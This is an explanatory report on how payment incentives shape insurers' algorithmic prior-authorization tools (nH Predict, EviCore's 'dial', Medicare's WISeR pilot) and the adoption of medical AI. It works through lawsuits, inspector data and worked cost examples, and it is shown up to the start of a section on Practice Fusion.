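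The CVS documents show more clearly how money can influence the choice of a model. CVS tested a model it had built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should deny. In 2022, CVS set aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward." CVS may have been right that some of the cases should be denied, but in these documents it judged both the model and the plan by what they would cost the company.

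### What the lawsuit has and hasn't decided

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The suit alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. In its latest reply, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it didn't cover the care Lokken received after the denial, but rejects the central allegations.

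In February 2025, a judge let two claims in the case continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, as Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. Federal Medicare law ruled out several others. Both surviving claims rest on statements to members in plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

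The main question is therefore who made the decisions, not whether they were medically right. The plaintiffs argue in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the review they had been promised. They could win on that basis even if many of the denials were medically justified. UnitedHealth could win by showing that doctors made the decisions, even if the doctors were often wrong.

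The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over internal material on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over material on what savings it expected from buying naviHealth and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The company doesn't have to produce the tool's source code, rules or data, so the plaintiffs may learn what the tool was for without being able to test its predictions. The order does not rule on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage.

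By late September 2026, the allegations remained unproved and the court had not certified a class. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and required the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may move, because on 1 September the magistrate judge asked both sides to propose new deadlines. In the same entry, listed as a *Scheduling Order* (2026), the judge let UnitedHealth add a defence and gave the plaintiffs more time for expert evidence.

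### Where the "90 percent error rate" comes from

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had "a 90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal (quoted by the law firm AGG in *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*). Potter explains that the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were eventually reversed.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and 90 appeals succeed. If every appeal reaches the right answer, 90 denials were wrong and 10 were right. The other 900 are unknown. If all 900 were right, the insurer wrongly denied 9% of the total. If all were wrong, it wrongly denied 990, or 99%. In general, with a as the share of denials appealed and v as the share of appeals that succeed:

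a × v ≤ share wrongly denied ≤ a × v + (1 − a)

If patients appealed only 0.2% of denials, as the complaint suggests, and won 90% of those appeals, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. This range widens as fewer patients appeal, because appeal results cover only the denials that patients contested.

The 90% figure would be right if appealed and unappealed denials were equally likely to be wrong. People with strong cases may be more willing to appeal, which would make 90% too high. But patients who are very ill, confused or without family may be the least able to appeal and the most likely to need more care.

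Appeal reviewers also make mistakes. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost her first two appeals against UnitedHealthcare before a judge ordered the company to pay for her stay in full. A reversal rate also doesn't measure the accuracy of the tool's predictions, because it covers only denials, and the tool also makes predictions for patients whose coverage nobody disputed.

Federal inspectors have since published better data on requests to enter a nursing facility. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined 19 insurers. They cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). In June 2024, these insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers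 reversed 95% of the appealed denials. By the formula, between 17% and 99% of all the denials were wrong.

Even the 17% figure is right only if every reversed denial was a mistake. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an insurer may reverse a denial to keep the case from an independent reviewer, because losing there would hurt the plan's quality rating. Insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals. Their first decisions on those requests may have been better, or they may have had more reason to uphold the denials, since traditional Medicare pays about $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay and $16,000 for a nursing facility stay.

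NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures cover requests for admission, not decisions to end a stay, and don't show what part nH Predict played in the decisions. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used the tool to screen admission requests, and the current employee said this stopped in the summer of 2023.

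Simple rules can also restrict care. Until November 2023, naviHealth's frontline staff couldn't approve rehabilitation for most nursing home residents and had to send those requests to a physician. Current and former employees said the physicians usually refused. NaviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex. Across all the companies in the inspectors' 2024 data, reviewers denied 40% of requests from nursing home residents and 11% of other requests.

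### Why a wrong denial can still pay

Suppose 100 patients each need a nursing-facility stay that would cost their insurer $10,000 more than care at home, and the insurer refuses all 100 stays. At the rates the inspectors found, 18 patients appeal and 17 win. The insurer pays for those 17 stays and saves $830,000 on the other 83. If each appeal costs $500 to handle, the insurer's net saving is $821,000.

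The insurer's gain would shrink if patients who went without care returned to hospital. At $15,000 per hospital stay, about 55 of the 83 patients would have to return before the insurer lost money on the refusals. A poor quality rating or members leaving the plan would add to the insurer's costs. But appeals alone would discourage these refusals only if nearly everyone appealed.

Winning an appeal against the end of a stay may help a patient only briefly. A former naviHealth case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. She estimated a win gained the patient three or four days. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, but lost the third a few days later. He went home with a fever and was soon back in hospital with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth said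 repeat denials can happen because an obstacle to going home has been resolved, or because it disagrees with the appeal decision.

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. An insurer could use such a model to find its mistakes early. It could also use the model to approve only the requests where the patient would probably appeal a denial and win. In the example above, it would approve the 17 patients who were going to win and refuse the other 83. Only one of them would appeal, and that appeal would fail. The reversal rate would fall from 94% to zero, although all 83 still needed the care. The subcommittee's report doesn't say that UnitedHealthcare used a model this way.

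### PxDx and the one-second review

Cigna's PxDx system raises a similar question about human review, though it doesn't predict anyone's recovery. It uses fixed rules to check whether Cigna accepts the diagnosis on a claim for the procedure billed. A doctor then signs off on denying the claims that fail. According to a lawsuit complaint that Potter describes, Cigna's doctors could deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is accurate, nobody could have been reading the patients' records. Cigna has said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine services and that the check happens after patients receive care. In that case, a denial can leave them with a bill, but it doesn't cut their treatment short.

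Doctors using PxDx allegedly had no time to disagree with the software. According to the accounts from naviHealth, staff there met patients and often did disagree, but risked their jobs if stays ran long. In both cases, a company can truthfully say that a doctor made the final decision, but it would be more informative to know how often reviewers overrule the software and what happens to them when they do.

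### The case for letting payers limit care

Insurers say their tools guide care while clinicians decide on coverage. NaviHealth told STAT that nH Predict helps families and providers plan the care a patient will need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have also required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. An estimate can help with planning, because a patient who expects to leave in about 17 days has time to arrange a ramp or a home helper.

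Insurers also have reason to question long stays, since facilities paid by the day gain from extending them. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth and once ran Medicare, said that many patients used to spend 20 days in a nursing home because the rules allowed it. A former case manager supported using nH Predict because most patients want to go home, where their risk of infection is also lower. NaviHealth itself could profit from shorter stays, because it had offered insurers contracts that gave it a share of the savings.

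Better evidence on what happens when payers control care comes from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. ReachMD's *Random Medicaid Assignment Finds Lower Costs Under Managed Care* (2026) summarizes a study in the *American Economic Review* of nearly 100,000 people randomly assigned to either private managed care or a publicly run fee-for-service system. Without random assignment, private plans might look cheaper just because they attract healthier members.

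Private management cost 5.6% less, mainly because the plans controlled prescriptions and switched patients to cheaper drugs. Lower prices for outpatient services also contributed. The researchers found no decrease in quality for prescriptions. For medical benefits, private management saved only a little, and both quality of care and patients' satisfaction fell.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a cheaper drug can often work as well as an expensive one, whereas a patient who can't yet stand has no substitute for another week of nursing care. The study didn't test nH Predict or any other algorithm, and most people in Medicaid are younger than nursing-facility patients. It does show that payers can cut some spending without measurable harm, but savings on prescriptions are weak evidence that an insurer can safely shorten a nursing-facility stay.

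## What happens when the company running the algorithm is paid from the savings?

Insurers often hire another company to review requests for treatment, and some contracts let that company keep part of the money its refusals save. NaviHealth offered insurers terms like these. Such contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't work out what a reviewer gains by refusing a request. But the government has published the payment formula for WISeR, a pilot that brought AI-assisted prior authorization to selected services in traditional Medicare in 2026.

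### EviCore and "the dial"

The insurer Cigna owns EviCore, which reviews requests for more than 100 insurers, including several of Cigna's rivals. Its decisions affect about 100 million people, or roughly one in three Americans with insurance. In 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated the company using internal documents, corporate data and dozens of interviews, mostly with people who spoke anonymously.

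When a doctor's office submits a request, EviCore's algorithm estimates the chance of approval. Requests that score above a threshold are approved automatically. Nurses and doctors check the rest against the company's guidelines, and only a doctor can refuse a request. Some insiders call the algorithm "the dial" because, according to five former employees, the company can change how many requests go to review. For example, it might set the threshold at 75% or raise it to 95% to review more requests.

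In this invented example, EviCore receives 1,000 requests.

| Score | Requests | Denials if staff review them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 10 |
| 75% to 95% | 300 | 45 |
| Below 75% | 200 | 100 |

With the threshold at 75%, staff review 200 requests and deny 100. At 95%, they review 500 and deny 145. Denials rise by 45%, although the scores are the same and a doctor makes every denial.

The 45 extra denials could be right or wrong. The score estimates whether a request will be approved, which is different from whether the patient needs the care. More reviews will catch more pointless scans but also give reviewers more chances to make mistakes. Gail Miller, a doctor who joined EviCore in 2018, said she had to decide at least 15 cases an hour, often outside her specialty. The other 255 patients in the middle row still get approval, but later.

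EviCore promised insurers that they would spend $3 less on care and other costs for every $1 they paid the company. Some insurers pay it a flat rate. Under its more lucrative "risk contracts," EviCore takes over responsibility for paying certain claims. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer.

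As with the thresholds for treatment, the most profitable setting depends on who bears which costs. Suppose a review costs EviCore $40 and the company keeps the full price of every $1,000 scan it refuses. A review pays for itself if the chance of refusal is above 4%, so EviCore earns the most by reviewing every request that the algorithm gives less than a 96% chance of approval. If the insurer takes half the savings, the most profitable threshold falls to 92%. Under a flat rate, each review only adds to EviCore's costs, but an insurer that sees no savings may not renew its contract. Former employees said EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without clients' knowledge because the algorithm wasn't saving them enough money. EviCore also approved more requests when doctors or employers complained about refusals.

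ProPublica found that EviCore had refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, since 2021, and compared this with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. The comparison is weak because EviCore specializes in expensive procedures, while the Medicare Advantage figure covers all kinds of requests. Denial rates also vary by type of insurance. KFF figures for 2025, reported in Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*, are 12% for Medicare Advantage, 14% for private Medicaid plans and 18% for plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces. The former employees' accounts are better evidence about the dial than the Arkansas rate.

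Denials account for only part of the savings. When EviCore reviewed scans for Vermont's Medicaid programme, requests for heart imaging fell by 38% in just over a year. An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect" and said doctors make fewer inappropriate requests once they know someone is checking. Doctors say they also give up on legitimate requests.

One of the patients in the investigation was Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder from Ohio who was short of breath and had a weak heart. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterization, which typically costs about $3,500, and later approved a stress test, which costs about $315. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Of four cardiology experts who reviewed the case for ProPublica, three considered the catheterization appropriate and one would have started with the stress test. Specialists with time to study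 a case can disagree, so we can't tell from a refusal rate alone how many refusals were wrong.

EviCore replied through Cigna that it uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and follows its guidelines the same way for every client. It also said that the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers, and that the most common reason for a denial is missing information. Even if all of this is true, the dial could still raise denials, because an algorithm that only approves requests can be set to approve fewer of them.

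### How WISeR works

WISeR stands for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, started it on 1 January 2026 and plans to continue it until the end of 2031. It covers six states, each with its own vendor: Arizona (Zyter), New Jersey (Genzeon), Ohio (Innovaccer), Oklahoma (Humata Health), Texas (Cohere Health) and Washington (Virtix Health). In the first year, it applies to 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

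Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), providers can either request approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays. The vendor normally has three days to answer a request, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. It can use AI to assess requests, but a clinician must review every denial (which CMS calls a non-affirmation) before the vendor issues it.

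A provider can resubmit a denied request as often as it likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician. To appeal formally, the provider must first deliver the treatment, bill for it and have the claim refused, because Medicare's appeal rights apply to denied claims. If the patient goes without treatment, there is no claim to appeal.

Medicare doesn't pay the vendor for approvals. For each denial that qualifies, it pays:

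payment = regional benchmark × (1 − WISeR discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

- The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient received the service, without the patient's share. It includes most other items billed for the same day.
- The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's existing contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It removes savings that Medicare was already making.
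- The quality multiplier is 100% if the vendor earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% if it earns 60% to 84%, and 90% if it earns less.

For claims reviewed after treatment, the amount Medicare would have paid replaces the benchmark.

CMS waits at least 120 days after the end of each quarter before it settles the payments. If the provider resubmits within 120 days of the denial and wins approval, the vendor earns nothing. If a claim succeeds on appeal after CMS has paid the vendor, CMS takes the payment back. The guide lists no additional charge for a reversal. The National Law Review described earlier terms that let CMS hold the payment for up to a year if the provider resubmitted.

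CMS treats a resubmission after the 120-day limit as a new request. If a patient then gets approval on day 130, the vendor appears to keep its payment for the first denial, even though the denial only delayed Medicare's spending.

### What a vendor gains from one doubtful denial

Suppose a vendor receives a request that it could reasonably approve or deny. The benchmark is $1,000, the discount is 4% and the vendor has a top quality score, so it earns $1,000 × 0.96 × 0.25 = $240 if it denies the request and the denial stands. The provider has a 50% chance of contesting the denial and a contest has an 80% chance of succeeding, so the chance of a reversal is 40%. A denial costs the vendor $20 for the clinician's review, plus $40 if the provider contests it, so the expected extra cost is $20 + 0.5 × $40 = $40. All these numbers are invented except the 25% rate.

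If P is the payment, r the chance of a reversal, F any penalty for a reversal and c the expected extra cost, the vendor's expected gain from denying the request instead of approving it is:

gain = (1 − r) × P − r × F − c

| Contract terms | Expected gain from denying |
|---|---|
| The vendor keeps its $240 even after a reversal | $240 − $40 = $200 |
| WISeR: the vendor loses the $240 after a reversal | 0.6 × $240 − $40 = $104 |
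| WISeR with the lowest quality score | 0.6 × $216 − $40 = about $90 |
| WISeR plus a $240 penalty for each reversal | $104 − 0.4 × $240 = $8 |
| WISeR plus a $500 penalty for each reversal | $104 − 0.4 × $500 = −$96 |
| The same fee for approving and denying | −$40 |
| The vendor keeps all the savings, as in some EviCore contracts | 0.6 × $1,000 − $40 = $560 |

Under WISeR's actual terms, the vendor gains an expected $104 by denying the request. Taking back the payment after a reversal reduces the gain, but denying is still profitable whenever the expected payment (here 0.6 × $240 = $144) exceeds the expected handling costs (here $40). A penalty of more than $260 per reversal would make approval more profitable. A flat fee would too, but it would favor approval even when the treatment is useless.

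The penalty needed depends on how often providers contest denials. Patients and providers appealed only 18% of the nursing-facility denials that federal inspectors examined, and about 17% of all the denials were reversed. At those rates, the penalty in this example would have to be about $1,000, more than four times the payment.

The vendor's incentive to deny also depends on the price of the service, and is strongest for expensive procedures such as implants. With the same discount and chances, the vendor would lose about $11 by denying a $200 service but gain $2,840 by denying a $20,000 one. However, providers also have more reason to contest denials of expensive procedures.

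The quality multiplier has little effect on a single decision, but it can affect a vendor's overall policy. Suppose a vendor with a top quality score earns $240 on each of 10,000 denials, or $2.4 million. It then adds 1,000 doubtful denials, 600 of which stand, and its score falls into the middle band. The 5% cut applies to all 10,600 payments, leaving the vendor about $23,000 worse off. If it adds 2,000 doubtful denials instead, it comes out about $74,000 ahead. The multiplier can therefore deter a modest increase in denials but not a large one, and it can't reduce payments any further for a vendor already in the lowest band.

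CMS has stronger sanctions. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says CMS can withhold payment or remove a vendor from the programme for inaccurate decisions. A vendor that expected an audit to find its doubtful denials might avoid them, even if it would gain $104 from each. CMS also argues that the formula encourages vendors to decide correctly the first time, because they bear the cost of every resubmission but can earn only one payment per patient for a service. That argument depends on most wrongly denied providers resubmitting, because wrong denials are still profitable if many give up.

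WISeR's terms are better than EviCore's risk contracts in one respect. EviCore gains when doctors stop requesting procedures, but a WISeR vendor that discouraged requests would reduce its own income, because it earns nothing from requests doctors never make.

### Results from the first year

Much of what the public knows about how WISeR operates comes from about 1,000 pages of CMS records, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit and released in September 2026. Two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. Vendors missed the three-day limit for many requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days.

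In Texas, Cohere Health approved 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to Washington Post Intelligence figures in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Doctors therefore approved more than half of the requests that weren't approved at first (22 of every 38). This suggests that human review made a difference, though it doesn't show whether the remaining 16% should have been turned down. Virtix's results were very different, but the two vendors may have received different kinds of requests.

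EFF published more than 800 further pages of records on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, by Hanson, describes letters in those records from CMS to four of the vendors. In February, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It told Zyter that the company had sent no decision letters. In March, it asked Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions." CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments after the company missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal.

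Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said that it had joined about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

A rushed launch is a more likely cause of most of these delays than the payment formula, because a vendor earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided. About a month before the start date, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. Medicare pays vendors only for denials, so Innovaccer would have earned nothing from those requests. Still, the formula gives vendors little financial reason to hire staff to speed up approvals.

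A provider in Ohio wrote of patients "crying in pain because their procedures are being delayed." In Washington, 16 hospitals told the state hospital association that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to be approved, according to Hanson's account of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Snapshot Report*. Hospitals lose income when procedures don't go ahead, so they aren't neutral, but CMS's own letters also document long waits.

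These accounts don't include figures on appeals. In June 2026, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for each state's appeal rate, along with decision times and the shares of requests that vendors approved, denied and dismissed. A low appeal rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because providers have to treat the patient before they can appeal.

The first study of the programme's effect on care, by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*, compared the six states with others over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the programme. The data also include people who aren't in Medicare. If people outside traditional Medicare received half of the injections and their use didn't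 change, the fall among traditional Medicare patients would be about 30%.

### Medicare's case and the critics' reply

CMS argues that fee-for-service encourages unnecessary treatment, which harms patients and wastes money. Its request for applications, *WISeR Model RFA*, cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of American health spending. CMS chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud and overuse, and Levin-Scherz notes that the six states had long had high rates of them. Vendors must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, so in principle they refuse only care that Medicare was never supposed to cover.

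CMS also expects AI to make approvals faster. *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reports that some Medicare Advantage plans approve requests almost instantly when the clinical criteria are very clear. An honest provider with good records would then lose little time. Providers who submit at least 10 requests in an assessment period and have 90% of them approved can also earn an exemption from review.

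Critics accept that some of this care is wasteful, but object to how WISeR looks for it. Yaver (2026) argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that the programme creates administrative barriers and delays critical care for the patients who need it most. EFF points out that AI recommendations often influence the people who are supposed to check them, and that little is known about the vendors' systems. It is also concerned that the programme could expand, because a 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions.

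The payment method is the hardest part of WISeR to defend, because Medicare could have AI-assisted review without it. Hanson notes that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews instead of receiving a share of the savings. CMS could have paid the WISeR vendors the same way and still tested whether their software finds waste. A share of the savings gives vendors a reason to look hard for waste, but it pays them the same for a denial that spares a patient a useless operation as for one that leaves a patient in pain, as long as neither is overturned.

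The savings may also be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and that this spending has grown mainly because prices have risen. Prior authorization doesn't directly affect prices. At the same time, CMS changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, which could reduce spending much more than prior authorization does.

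### What data would show whether patients needed the care?

The fall in use doesn't settle the dispute. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*, the study can't determine whether the care patients went without was necessary. The figures that DelBene's office requested wouldn't show this either, because they describe the review process rather than the patients.

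A more useful test would have independent specialists review the complete medical records for a random sample of approved and denied requests, including denials that nobody contested, without knowing the vendor's decisions. The results should separate requests that lacked a document from requests for inappropriate treatment, since a vendor can deny either kind.

Researchers would also need data on patients' pain, ability to walk, use of painkillers, and any later emergency visits or surgery. Comparing approved patients with denied ones would be misleading because the two groups probably differed before the decision. It would be fairer to compare patients of doctors just above the 90% approval rate that exempts them from review with patients of doctors just below it, since these patients are probably similar. If the exempt doctors' patients received more injections but recovered no better,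 most of the extra injections were probably unnecessary. If they recovered better, the reviews were probably blocking useful care. The comparison would be less reliable if vendors used their power to lower the 90% threshold for some doctors, or if doctors near the threshold changed which requests they submitted.

Ohio may offer another test. If Innovaccer approved every request in the first months, as planned, researchers could compare patients from those months with similar patients who applied after full review began.

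Both comparisons leave out patients whose doctors never made a request. To include them, researchers would have to follow everyone with a relevant condition, such as severe back pain, in the six states and elsewhere. EFF's list of the released records includes contracts for evaluating WISeR, so CMS has at least arranged a study. The evaluators could use Medicare claims to see which treatments and emergency visits followed a denial, but they would have to ask patients about their pain and how well they can walk.

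## How does money decide which medical AI is used and what it recommends?

Even an accurate medical AI system can serve one party's financial interests, because people decide whether to buy it, which patients to use it on, and whether to let outsiders pay to influence what it displays. Payment rules can determine whether a tool spreads at all, and software for reading mammograms is an early example.

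### Mammography software and Medicare's extra payment

Computer-aided detection marks areas on a mammogram that might be cancer, and a radiologist then reads the image as usual. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. According to *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies published in 2007 and 2015 found no gain in diagnostic accuracy.

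Medicare paid clinics an extra fee for each mammogram they read with software that marks possible cancers. At $10 per mammogram, a hypothetical clinic that reads 10,000 mammograms a year would collect $100,000 in extra fees. If the software cost $40,000 a year, the clinic would come out $60,000 ahead, even if the software never found a cancer that the radiologist would have missed. False marks could bring in more money, because the clinic can also bill for the follow-up scans.

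The timing doesn't prove that the fee caused the software to spread. Radiologists may also have wanted protection against lawsuits over missed cancers, and Medicare made its decision years before the large studies came out. But clinics were paid per use, so they couldn't have learned from the fee that the software wasn't helping. Medicare eventually included the extra fee in the price of the mammogram, so a clinic now earns the same with or without the software.

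These results apply to the older software. Newer systems can take over part of the radiologist's work, and the MASAI trial tested whether one reader with AI support could replace the usual two for lower-risk mammograms.

### Who pays for a medical AI tool today?

A provider that pays a vendor a licence or per-use fee needs a way to recover the cost. *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI* (Abramoff, Dai and Zou, 2024) describes several. Abramoff is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which makes AI for eye examinations, so he has a stake in the subject.

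| Route | What brings the provider money | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code | Each use of the tool | Using it on more patients |
| Temporary add-on payment | Each use, for a limited time | Adopting it early, and perhaps dropping it later |
| Quality bonus | Reaching a target for the whole patient population | Using it where the target is within reach |
| Risk adjustment | Recorded diagnoses that raise the payment | Looking for new diagnoses |
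| Capitation | Nothing extra | Using it where it saves time or prevents later costs |

A permanent billing code gives a vendor the most secure income, but getting one is slow and expensive. The vendor has to build support among doctors' organizations and then persuade Medicare to set a price. Private insurers often follow Medicare's lead. If a tool has no code and no other route to payment, the provider has to pay for the licence itself.

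Quality bonuses can reward a small improvement but not a large one, because they often depend on a single cut-off. One Medicare measure requires 80% of a provider's diabetic patients to have a yearly eye examination. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 diabetic patients and examines 600 of them. It buys an AI system that can diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist, and examines another 150. That brings it to 75%, which typically still earns no bonus. A clinic of the same size that already examines 780 patients would reach the cut-off with only 20 more.

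The second clinic therefore has a much stronger financial reason to buy the system, even though it has fewer unexamined patients (220, compared with 400 at the first). Once either clinic has examined 800 patients, the bonus gives it no reason to examine the rest.

Abramoff and colleagues say many providers use the eye system mainly to improve their quality scores and don't bill for it. They report that quality payments can be worth up to ten times as much per patient as billing, but their source is a personal communication from one community health centre in California.

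The same eye system can also raise risk-adjusted payments at first, because more patients will have eye disease on record. If early treatment then keeps those patients healthier, the payments may fall again. A provider that looks only a year or two ahead would count only the increase.

### Does AI spread first where providers can bill for it?

The best evidence of which medical AI is used comes from insurance claims. In a study that Abramoff and colleagues discuss, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched commercial insurers' claims for billing codes that cover medical AI. A handful of tools accounted for most of the use, and the two most common uses were assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease. The FDA had authorized 692 AI systems by around that time, so most authorized tools rarely or never appeared in the claims.

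The eye disease figures support the idea that payment drives adoption. According to Abramoff and colleagues, use began to climb right after Medicare started paying for the examination nationwide. They also blame a lack of reimbursement for the 2023 bankruptcy of Pear Therapeutics, which they say had several regulatory approvals and ample evidence that its software improved patients' outcomes.

However, claims data inevitably make billing look important, because a tool without a billing code generates no claims. They also miss eye examinations that clinics use only for quality scores, and the commercial claims leave out Medicaid. Demand may also affect which tools get codes, since a tool that doctors already want has a better chance of getting one.

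Medical AI tends to spread where somebody can recover its cost, and a billing code is one of several ways to do so. Some of the fastest-spreading tools have no billing code of their own. Hospitals bought AI scribes partly to reduce burnout and partly because fuller notes can support higher bills. Doctors adopted the chatbot OpenEvidence, discussed below, because it was free.

Recovering the cost of a medical AI tool is weak evidence that it benefits patients. Medicare's payments helped spread mammography software that didn't improve accuracy. They also helped spread automated eye examinations, for which Abramoff and colleagues cite randomized trials showing better follow-up care and higher productivity among eye specialists.

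### Why providers might support AI and then oppose it

Payment can also slow a useful tool down. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap* models this for services such as reading chest X-rays, where a provider earns a fee for each review, meaning a professional's interpretation and written report. For each case in which the provider uses AI:

provider's gain = B − θ × x

Here B is the savings the provider keeps because AI helps with tasks such as measurements, θ is the profit on one review, and x is the number of paid reviews per case that AI replaces.

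Suppose a review earns the provider $50 in profit and AI assistance saves $25 per report. While a radiologist still writes the report, the provider gains $25. Once AI can do the whole job, the provider loses the $50 profit but keeps the $25 in savings, because in this model it runs the AI service. That leaves it $25 worse off than without AI.

The change is gradual in practice because some reports are harder than others. The paper assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve and that AI can assist with a given report well before it can replace it. With its example parameters, converted into the dollar amounts above, the provider's position changes as AI improves:

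| Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can replace | Provider's average gain per case |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | $3 |
| 50% | 16% | $5 |
| 84% | 50% | −$4 |
| 98% | 84% | −$18 |

Providers can influence what payers cover by lobbying or sitting on advisory bodies. Suppose a payer values a dollar for patients twice as highly as a dollar for providers. If providers lose $18 on each case, the payer will cover AI only where patients gain more than $9 from it, after costs, although it should cover every case where patients gain anything. As AI improves, the providers' loss approaches $25 and the cut-off rises towards $12.50, so patients just below the cut-off miss out on more than before. This is the "adoption gap" in the paper's title.

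In the first two rows of the table, the same influence works in the other direction because providers profit from AI and push payers to cover it, even for some patients who would be better off without it. Computer-aided mammography fits this pattern, since radiologists kept their fee for reading the image. The paper uses this example as an illustration and makes no claim about anyone's motives.

A payer could also win providers' support by requiring a paid human review alongside the AI, even where the review adds little. The model predicts more of these requirements than patients would choose to pay for. If providers receive a fixed payment per case, however, they would push for too few reviews, because an extra review takes time and brings in no fee.

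If the model is right, tools that remove few fees will also meet the least resistance. AI that takes measurements saves time without removing a fee. An automated eye examination removes few fees if it mostly reaches patients no specialist would have examined. AI that reports normal chest X-rays would remove many fees, because most screening images are normal. Researchers have studied this kind of reporting in Danish public hospitals, where doctors earn salaries based on hours and wouldn't lose a fee.

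This argument is theoretical. The paper analyses no new data, and the sums in its example are assumptions, but it does cite a real event consistent with the theory. In 2020, two American radiology organizations told the FDA that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets images without a physician's confirmation, including systems that only pick out normal scans. However, they also argued that AI's performance might vary between hospitals, a concern that a radiologist who cared only about safety could have raised.

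To test whether safety or income explains radiologists' objections to an AI tool, researchers could show the same tool and accuracy results to radiologists paid per reading and to salaried ones. If safety is the main concern, the two groups should object about equally. If the salaried group objects much less, income probably matters. This assumes that the two groups see similar patients and face similar risks of being sued.

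### Practice Fusion and the alert a drug maker paid for

In these cases, money affects whether a provider uses a tool. In the Practice Fusion case, a drug company paid to influence what the software recommended. The facts below come from a 2020 U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, which separates what the company admitted from what the government only alleged.

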